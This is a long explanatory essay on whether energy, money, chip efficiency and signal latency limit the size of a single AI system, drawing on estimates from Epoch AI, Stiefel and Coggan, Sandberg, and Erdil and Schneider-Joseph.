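Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised scores on the factual questions by an average of only 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Reasoning may help a model recall facts it has stored but can't easily retrieve.

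Extra time also helps less when a model can't tell a good step from a bad one, and the operator pays for the additional tokens with every question. A larger network costs more to train and more per token, but it may need far fewer tokens.

Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (September 2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after text prediction in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's change of direction in 2025 is often cited as evidence that size no longer matters.

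This is good evidence that capability can rise while training compute falls, but it is weak evidence about parameter counts, because OpenAI has not published either model's size. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

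### Are parameters comparable to synapses?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Hinton suggested that these models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does.

A simpler explanation is that the models have read much more. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2 billion words in 50 years. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words, more than 5,000 times as many. No person could read that much, so Hinton's comparison doesn't show how much a brain could store. The comparison also leaves out what people learn by seeing, moving and dealing with others, which a quiz about facts wouldn't measure.

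Comparing storage per connection doesn't settle the matter either. Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and concluded that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Each synapse could therefore store about 4.7 bits, or log₂(26). If human synapses were similar, 100 trillion of them could hold 470 trillion bits. A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each would hold 3.6 trillion bits, about 1/130 as much.

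But the two figures measure different things. The 4.7 bits describe how many states a synapse can have, while the 3.6 bits describe how much information researchers could recover from a trained model. A computer often stores a parameter as a 16-bit number, which would count as up to 16 bits by the measure used for synapses. Nobody has measured how much usable knowledge a brain stores per synapse.

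Parameters and synapses also work differently. A parameter normally stays fixed after training, and the computer applies the same one at every position in a text. A synapse keeps changing while the brain is in use, works at only one place, and may sit on a branch of a neuron that processes signals partly on its own. It might take several parameters to imitate one synapse, or many synapses to do the work of one parameter. So it isn't useful to call a trillion-parameter model "one percent of a brain", and we can't tell from a parameter count when a machine will match a person.

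### Larger models still tend to do better

Testing whether size still helps requires comparing large and small models trained in the same way at about the same time. A small model from 2026 may beat a large one from 2024, but the two differ in method as well as size, so the result doesn't show that builders have stopped gaining from size.

In each of the three generations of Meta's Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied, capability rose with the logarithm of training compute. Models in the same generation trained on broadly similar amounts of text, so most of the extra compute went into additional parameters. At the average slope, ten times the compute raises capability by 0.39 points, about as much as 16 months of better methods would by the team's central estimate. The slope was lower for Llama 3.1 than for the two earlier generations, and the researchers could not explain why.

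In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to predict how much a larger training run should help. Meta released them all within eight months, so methods had little time to improve. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for its initial training on text, and its results were on or above the predicted trend. This is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison, because better methods developed in the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 should also have raised the results.

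Training for particular tasks can outweigh a difference in size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is consistent with the Llama results because the two companies trained their models differently, but it means that size alone doesn't predict which of two models will do a given job better. According to tmychow, most leading models after GPT-4 were smaller than it because researchers had found cheaper ways to improve them.

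Methods that let developers match a model's capability with fewer parameters can also make large models more capable. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time, even though smaller models were more capable per parameter. Its lead over small models was probably brief. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models that can run on a personal computer match the best models in less than a year.

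## Would the supply of energy stop a single AI system from growing?

Larger models still tend to beat smaller ones of the same generation, so a company that wants the most capable system has a reason to keep adding connections. Each connection the system uses takes electricity. By late 2026 the computing hardware at the largest AI site could draw about 1 gigawatt, which is more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. By one estimate, a machine far more intelligent than people would need hundreds of times the power of the whole United States. That estimate depends on the power needed to simulate a brain in biological detail, which today's AI systems don't do. The time it takes to build power supplies and the money needed for chips would limit growth much sooner.

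### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate how much power an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would draw. They call their formula the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, estimated at 12 watts. The ratio f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed, and s is the factor by which it must exceed it.

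They take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took a supercomputer that drew 270 kilowatts (kW).
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 GW.
3. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives the efficiency ratio, which they print as 9 × 10^8.
4. The computer needed more than 8 hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a brain. They multiply the ratio by 3 × 10^4 to correct for this, and get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

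They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. A machine that exceeds one person by that factor would need 12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 watts, or about 970 terawatts (TW; one terawatt is 1,000 GW). That is roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, which was about 1.2 TW. To exceed all 8 billion people combined by the same factor, the machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output.

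Step 3 contains an arithmetic error, because 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed ratio. With the correct value, exceeding one person takes about 240 TW, still 200 times US capacity, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

The brain's 12 watts cancel out, because the calculation divides the power of the simulation by 12 watts to get f, then multiplies by 12 watts again. A brain that used 1,200 watts would give the same answer. The result therefore depends on how much power a computer needs to simulate a brain, not on how efficient the brain is.

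The other two factors are also open to question. Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, and a machine could far exceed any single person without exceeding everyone combined. The value of 3 for s holds if intelligence rises in proportion to brain size. If doubling intelligence took four times the resources, s would be 9, a small change compared with the uncertainty in f.

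Stiefel and Coggan described a "hard limit" in their preprint, but in the published article they changed this to a "significant if not insurmountable barrier", which hardware modelled on biology might overcome.

### Does a machine have to simulate a brain?

Stiefel and Coggan agree that an AI need not copy the brain's anatomy, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare this to an ox and a car, which are built differently but do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance. They also consider their figure a lower bound, because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out many of the chemical and genetic processes inside cells.

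The comparison works for carts because physics defines work the same way for an ox and an engine, but thinking has no such measure. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg notes that a computer can add up a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. Whether the brain is more efficient than a computer therefore depends on the task.

Brains and computers each look extremely inefficient when they have to imitate the other, as reversing the Blue Brain comparison shows. If somebody takes 10 seconds to multiply two numbers on paper, their brain, running at 12 watts, uses 120 joules. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, could perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second on about 300 MW, or about 1.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation. By this test the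 computer is 80 trillion times as efficient as the brain, a bigger ratio than the one Stiefel and Coggan found in the brain's favour.

The amount of computation needed also depends on how detailed the simulation is. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply about 4 trillion operations per neuron for each second of brain activity. Sandberg cites a simpler model, by Eugene Izhikevich, that reproduces a neuron's firing with 13 operations per millisecond, or 13,000 per second, which is about 300 million times fewer. That count leaves out the synapses and most of the chemistry that Stiefel and Coggan think essential, so it may well be too low.

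The first row of the next table gives the power needed to exceed one person threefold, and the later rows change the assumptions. The second to fourth rows build on one another, and the last is a separate calculation.

| Assumption | Power needed |
|---|---|
| As printed | 970 TW |
| With the division corrected | 240 TW |
| On a machine as efficient as the supercomputer Frontier | 16 TW |
| With a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail | 16 GW |
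| With 10^18 operations per second per brain, on Colossus | 4.5 MW |

Frontier's efficiency and the thousandfold saving both come from an article by Stiefel and Coggan. They say the saving would reduce the problem without solving it, but together the two changes lower the requirement to about 1.4 percent of US capacity. The Frontier row is optimistic, since a brain simulation would probably not run at the machine's full speed. The figure of 10^18 operations in the last row is the median of several published estimates that the research group AI Impacts collected and Sandberg cites.

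*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) also assumes that a human-level AI uses as much energy as a brain simulation. It puts the brain at 10^20 operations per second and estimates that its most capable space probes would need dozens to hundreds of megawatts.

Sandberg was answering a similar claim by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 TW, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that 10 TW would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, which is more than most estimates of what a brain does. Colossus would need about 600 MW for the same number of operations. Most of this reduction comes from comparing specialised chips with average ones. The efficiency of a good graphics chip in 2016 would already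 have reduced Krauss's figure to about 16 GW. Sandberg concluded that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

### The power of one running copy

The power that actual AI models use is a better test. Mistral Large 4, an open model with 1.05 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 14 chips, or 16 to leave some memory free for its calculations. At Colossus, each chip accounts for about 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. One copy of the model running alone on 16 chips would therefore use about 24 kW.

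Operators normally run many conversations on the same chips, which reduces the power for each one. The model uses 52 billion parameters and performs about 10^11 operations per token. Assuming the chips reach 10 percent of their maximum speed, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second accounts for about 160 watts. Even a model with 15 trillion parameters, the top of Li's estimated range for GPT-5.5, would fit on about 190 of these chips and draw less than 300 kW.

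These figures are far above a brain's 12 to 25 watts. The comparison slightly favors the brain, because the computer's total includes cooling while the brain's leaves out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much power as the brain. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* argues that efficiency comparisons mean little unless they state such boundaries. But 300 kW is less than a hundred-millionth of the roughly 80 TW that Stiefel and Coggan's corrected calculation gives for one human brain.

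The best models of 2026 reached a METR time horizon of about 16 hours using roughly this much power. This is strong evidence against the premise that demanding intellectual work requires a brain's worth of detailed biological computation. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that they had already excluded successes in limited domains. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* similarly objects that some of the hardest tasks for machines are easy for people, such as driving to work safely. Nobody can measure how much power a machine that does everything a person does would use until one exists, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect it to need hundreds of terawatts.

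### The energy of one training run

Training takes far more energy than running one copy. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* reports that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a small town for a day. For later models, the best public information is usually the power of the cluster, the group of linked chips that did the training. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates this power for recent models and projects it to 2030. The table converts those estimates to energy by assuming 100 days at full power. Many training runs now last longer, but clusters don't always draw their maximum power.

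| Training run | Power | Energy over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 MW | 53 gigawatt-hours |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025), each | about 150 MW | 360 gigawatt-hours |
| Largest in 2028, projected | 1–2 GW | 2,400–4,800 gigawatt-hours |
| Largest in 2030, projected | 4–16 GW | 9,600–38,400 gigawatt-hours |

A 12-watt brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, so 360 gigawatt-hours would run more than 100,000 brains for that long. However, a company uses this energy only once and can then run any number of copies. The highest projection for 2030 is about 1 percent of the electricity the United States uses in a year.

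The energy needed for training also grows faster than the network. Doubling both the parameters and the training tokens takes four times the energy on the same chips, although the finished model uses only about twice the energy to produce each token. A brain's energy use grows only in proportion to its number of neurons.

Serving the public with a million copies of a system, at 160 watts each, would need 160 MW, but each copy is a separate mind, and the operator can spread them over many sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI companies used roughly equal amounts of power for training, experiments and running models. Forecasts of the whole industry's electricity use are therefore much higher than what any one system needs.

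### How fast the largest sites are growing

Pilz and colleagues tracked the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each year, their power needs doubled, their performance grew 2.5-fold, and their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which needed 300 MW.

By November 2026 three sites were far larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI bases these estimates on evidence such as permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

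The three figures cover only computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add about 20 percent, which brings New Carlisle to roughly 1.24 GW. That is four times the power of Colossus in March 2025, so power grew slightly faster than doubling each year over those 20 months.

If New Carlisle's power doubled every year, it would reach about 15 GW by the middle of 2030. Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing hardware in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. That would be growth of about 1.7-fold a year from New Carlisle, which would give around 8 GW in mid-2030 if it continued. Pilz and colleagues extended the earlier trend and got a similar figure, 9 GW.

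| Projection for 2030 | Power | Share of 1,200 GW of US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputer (Pilz and colleagues) | 9 GW | 0.75% |
| Largest training run (Epoch AI and EPRI) | 4–16 GW | 0.3–1.3% |
| All US AI data centres (Epoch AI and EPRI) | more than 50 GW | more than 4% |

So a single system could grow about tenfold from its 2026 level and still use around 1 percent of the country's generating capacity. Epoch AI cautions that its projection doesn't model the obstacles to supplying this much power, and that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

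Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity in November 2026, although New Carlisle had more power. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected almost no increase beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several larger sites should begin to open. Because the largest site's capacity grows in jumps, a year with little growth is weak evidence of a limit.

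The owner of a large site may also divide it among several jobs and customers rather than use it all for one training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If so, a company could have put more hardware into one run without building a larger site.

Data centres' total electricity use is rising too. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had been growing by 12 percent a year. Energy Central, an industry website, says they use 4–5 percent of electricity in the United States, and reports that EPRI expects this to reach 9–17 percent by 2030. AI accounts for only 15–25 percent of data centres' electricity use, so it uses roughly 1 percent of US electricity today.

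The strain is much greater in particular places, and the town next to a proposed site may have almost no spare capacity even if the country has plenty. EPRI estimates that data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and that their share could reach 41–59 percent by 2030. One training cluster in Memphis drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand.

### How efficient can chips become?

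A more efficient chip lets a builder train a larger network with the same power. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 percent a year, compared with 26 percent for a wider range of chips used in AI.

Smaller transistors account for much of the long-run improvement. A transistor is a switch, and a smaller one needs less electric charge to turn on or off, so it switches faster and wastes less energy as heat. *Neuromorphic engineering* (Leugering, 2024) traces the growth from 2,300 transistors in an early microprocessor to 200 billion in a modern graphics chip. Chips for AI also save energy by using less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. That saving can't continue for long, because 8 bits can be halved only three more times before reaching 1.

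More efficient buildings can save little electricity. If cooling and power conversion add 20 percent to the electricity a site's computers use, eliminating that overhead would save a sixth of the total.

Transistors are approaching physical limits. Leugering explains that modern ones are only a few nanometres across, while a silicon atom is about a fifth of a nanometre. At this size, electrons can tunnel through a switch that is supposed to be off, and the leakage wastes a growing share of the power. Clock speeds have barely risen since the early 2000s. Engineers can stack transistors in layers, but the heat still has to leave through the chip's surface, so doubling the number of layers means each one must use about half as much power.

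These are limits of a particular technology. A much lower limit comes from thermodynamics. To erase a bit, a computer must take a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 and force it into one known state. This reduces the number of possible states of the cell, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the computer to release some heat in exchange. The least possible amount is Landauer's limit:

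E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives the energy of switching a modern transistor as about 10^−17 joules, about 3,500 times Landauer's limit. It estimates that a simple arithmetic operation must release at least 10^−18 joules. This estimate is cautious, because the paper's formula gives a tenth of that or less. Colossus uses about 1.5 million times 10^−18 joules per operation. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, reaching 10^−18 joules would take nearly 50 years, but transistors would almost certainly stop improving at that rate much sooner.

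*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* uses an estimate of 10^16 operations per second for a brain. At that rate, the same minimum is a hundredth of a watt. Physics therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary device that matches a brain, but performance far beyond human level could still take a great deal of energy on conventional computers.

We also can't use Landauer's limit to calculate how much energy a mind needs unless we know how many bits it must erase. Even for the human brain, Sandberg's estimates vary widely depending on what counts as necessary computation. If every detail of the electrical activity at each synapse counts, the brain operates within a factor of about 20 of the limit. If only one yes-or-no decision per firing neuron counts, the brain could in principle run on less than a billionth of a watt. The limit also applies only to erasing information. A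 reversible computer keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it could use less energy. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that one could run fast enough, and Sandberg notes that correcting its errors would take energy too.

Other kinds of chip might improve efficiency well before then. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by using many simple units that send brief pulses only when there is a signal to pass on. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* estimates that the brain is about 10,000 times as efficient as one such analogue chip. A modern manufacturing process could make that design about 50 times as efficient, which would reduce the brain's advantage to about 200 times. This comparison uses simple model neurons, which Stiefel and Coggan would not accept as a match for real ones. Leugering, who works in the field, admits that few such chips have become commercial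 products and that researchers still mostly test them on toy problems.

### Power connections, chips or money?

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on the largest systems up to 2030. Their projected system would need 2 million chips costing about $200 billion. They think that number of chips is achievable given past growth in chip production, and that the cost is plausible given the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. But the system would also need 9 GW of power, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

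Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, so the difficulty is getting so much of it to one place quickly. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion. Running it at full power for a year would take about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $180 million at an illustrative price of $70 per megawatt-hour. Even over five years, the electricity would cost about 13 percent as much as the hardware. A company that has spent that much on chips can afford to pay well above the usual price for power if that gets the chips running sooner.

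Some companies already generate their own power. xAI ran gas generators at Colossus while it waited for a larger grid connection. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. This avoids the wait for a grid connection but adds a wait for equipment. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* describes a backlog of orders for new gas turbines. Training one model across several sites would also ease the problem, if the links between them were fast enough.

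After 2030, money probably becomes the tighter limit. The next table extends the projection by Pilz and colleagues, assuming that each year power doubles and hardware cost grows 1.9-fold.

| Year | Power | Share of 1,200 GW | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 GW | 0.75% | $200 billion |
| 2032 | 36 GW | 3% | $720 billion |
| 2034 | 144 GW | 12% | $2.6 trillion |
| 2037 | 1,152 GW | 96% | $18 trillion |

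An $18 trillion computer would cost more than half of what the US economy produces in a year, so nobody is likely to build one. The present growth in power must therefore slow well before one system uses all of today's US capacity, quite possibly in the early 2030s. EPRI also expects cost to become the key uncertainty, because a larger model might not earn back what it cost.

A system could still improve after its power supply stopped growing. Halving a model's excess loss takes about 49 times the compute, according to the corrected loss formula. If the performance of the largest machines keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will provide that much compute in a little over four years. If their power stayed fixed and only their efficiency improved, by a factor of 1.34 a year, reaching that level would take about 13 years with training runs of the same length.

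If chip efficiency stopped improving too, the energy argument would be much stronger. Halving the excess loss of a training run that used all of New Carlisle would take about 60 GW (5 percent of US capacity) instead of 1.24 GW. Halving it again would take nearly 3,000 GW, about two and a half times US capacity. Builders would then depend almost entirely on better training methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that these have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

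## Do distance and data movement limit the size of a single machine mind?

A company with enough electricity can keep adding chips, but those chips can work as one mind only if they exchange information quickly. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and 300 kilometres in a millisecond. By one estimate, delays would stop a three-month training run from growing beyond about 40,000 times the largest run known in 2025. Electricity and money would probably limit training well before that. Distance matters more once a model is running, because a mind that has to think faster needs its parts closer together.

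### Why a faster mind must be smaller or more modular

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the size of a thinking system with its speed:

S = length / (signal speed × time)

The time is how long one basic step takes, such as one cycle of a processor's clock, so S is the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. For a brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, so S is 1.

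The next table applies the formula to a chip, a building and a continent. It assumes that signals travel at 200,000 kilometres per second, the speed of light in optical fibre.

| System | Time to cross | S for a 0.5-nanosecond step | S for a 1-millisecond step | S for a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 3 cm | 0.15 nanoseconds | 0.3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Building, 300 m | 1.5 microseconds | 3,000 | 0.0015 | almost 0 |
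| Continent, 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds | 48 million | 24 | 0.005 |

Distance limits the size of a single machine mind only where distant parts must exchange data at every fast step. A 2-gigahertz processor has a cycle of 0.5 nanoseconds, so it would lose 3,000 cycles whenever it waited for a signal from the far end of the building. But if two halves of a system exchange data only once every five seconds, putting them on opposite sides of a continent adds almost no delay.

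The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. Sandberg takes this distance, more than twice the Earth's diameter, as the maximum size of a human-like mind that runs at human speed. By the same reasoning, a mind a thousand times faster could extend at most 30 kilometres, and one a million times faster only 30 metres.

Sandberg conjectures that modular design could get around this limit. In a brain, small local systems handle most tasks quickly, and slower systems that span many of them are used when needed. A machine with more such levels might grow much larger and still act as one mind, although its highest levels would be slow.

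He also considers a hypothetical planet-sized computer with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Each node is 0.3 millimetres across, small enough for a signal to cross in one step, but a signal takes about 40 billion steps to cross the whole machine. Only one of each node's roughly 100 links is long, yet the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around a ball of wiring.

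The number of nodes grows as the cube of the radius, while the volume of long links grows as the fourth power of the radius. The volume of long links therefore grows as the number of nodes to the power of 4/3, slightly faster than white matter grows with grey matter in mammals. So the argument's third step holds for this machine as well as for brains, at least when every node keeps the same share of long links.

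### How builders split a model across chips

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the network's layers, then work backward to calculate how each parameter should change. They use these changes, called gradients, to update the parameters before the next batch.

A large model needs far more memory and arithmetic than one chip can provide. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work:

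| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | part of the batch, using a full copy of the model | gradients for all parameters, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | part of each layer | partial results, at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | each token's intermediate values, when it moves to the next group of layers |
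| Expert parallelism | some of the experts in each layer | each token's intermediate values, when the router picks an expert on another chip |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. Suppose a unit must add up 12,000 products, and four chips calculate 3,000 each. Each chip has only part of the sum, so the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start. Data parallelism requires chips to exchange data less often, but in large amounts. Each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, or 400 gigabytes if each number takes two bytes.

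Pipeline parallelism moves little data but can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips hold successive layers and the whole batch passes through together, only one group works at a time. Splitting the batch into 64 pieces lets the groups work at the same time and cuts idle time from 88 percent to about 10 percent. Newer schedules can eliminate almost all idle time.

Builders combine these methods, but splitting the work more finely still leaves each chip with more data to move per calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications, while the chip reads or writes only 3n² numbers. Halving n cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 chip needs matrices with about 900 rows to stay busy. With much smaller matrices, it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

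### Moving a number takes more energy than adding it

Moving data also takes energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Dally and colleagues that puts the energy to add two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules. Fetching those numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, 65,000 times as much.

This ratio compares one of the operations that use the least energy with a kind of fetch that uses a lot. Chips save much of that energy by fetching a number once and using it many times. But even if a chip uses each pair of numbers 1,000 times, each addition's share of the fetch takes 65 times as much energy as the addition itself. The energy a network needs therefore depends on how many connections it has, how far its numbers travel and how often the chip reuses them.

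Wu and colleagues tested one way to reduce this traffic. They replaced the ordinary units in an image-recognition network with units modelled on the branches of real neurons. Each branch processes its inputs separately, and the unit sends on only the combined result. With the same number of parameters, the new networks did about as well as the ordinary one with a quarter as many units sending outputs. With an eighth as many, performance fell. They estimated the communication savings and did not measure the energy use of a chip built for such a network, but their result shows that a builder can reduce communication without removing connections.

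### How large can one training run become?

Directly testing the limits of training would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a theoretical model. They assumed a three-month run on H100 chips, with fast links inside groups of eight and slower links between groups. They found two limits.

At about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the links and memory can no longer supply data fast enough to keep the chips busy. Adding chips still helps, but each doubling then raises total speed by only about 60 to 70 percent.

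At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, extra chips stop helping at all. Some operations must follow one another, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including delays inside the chip and in the network. The limit follows in five steps:

1. The model has 100 layers, each with two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. One training step therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
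2. Ninety days have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for 430 trillion parameters.
5. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP.

This is a hard ceiling for a given design and training time, but a builder can raise it by changing either. The greatest possible compute is proportional to the square of this quantity:

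(tokens per batch × training time) / (layers × delay)

Doubling the batch therefore raises the limit fourfold, but batches can't grow indefinitely. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra precision helps very little.

Later evidence suggests that batches can be much larger than 4 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, reports that DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. It also extends a published trend to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The next table shows the formula's results when these and other changes are made one at a time.

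| Change | Latency limit on one run |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Nine months of training | 2.0 × 10^32 FLOP |
| A tenfold shorter delay | 2.2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 5.6 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Batches of 1.1 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10^36 FLOP |

These figures are for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula divides the limit by the ratio of total to active parameters. Epoch AI puts this ratio at about 18 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total and so about 37 billion active.

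A dense model with more layers also reaches the limit sooner, and builders of very large models have mostly added layers. Epoch AI separately estimated that the longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months.

Most of the 9-microsecond delay comes from chips and network equipment. The speed of light contributes little, since a signal could travel 1.8 kilometres through fibre in that time. If engineers cut the delay to 0.9 microseconds, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a generous lower bound for anything like present technology, light would cover only 180 metres of fibre, and the size of the building would start to matter.

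Faster links can raise the lower limit. Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks join 72 chips instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that if fast links joined all the chips, they would start to wait for data at 4 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Cutting the delay tenfold as well would raise that point to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, the largest training run known in October 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, runs would reach the lower limit about two and a half years after Grok 4 and the upper limit after about seven and a half years. But Epoch AI calculates that a 100-day run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 10 GW. On the same hardware, a 100-day run at the upper limit would need about 4,400 GW, nearly four times the generating capacity of the United States. So delay is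 unlikely to be what stops training runs from growing, though slow data movement could make them less efficient within a few years.

### Training one model at several sites

Large batches also make it possible to train one model across distant sites, which would help a company that can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI worked out a 10 GW example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would hold a copy of a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and process part of every batch.

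With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each step takes about 4.8 seconds. The sites then combine their gradients, which total about 1.15 million gigabits. Over links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, this takes about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signals to travel. Training would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

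The result depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, each step would take 0.27 seconds, and combining the gradients could make training take almost 80 percent longer. With the 4 million tokens that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, a step would take 17 milliseconds, less time than signals take to travel round the network. Nobody has yet shown that batches of 1.1 billion tokens work as well as the trend suggests.

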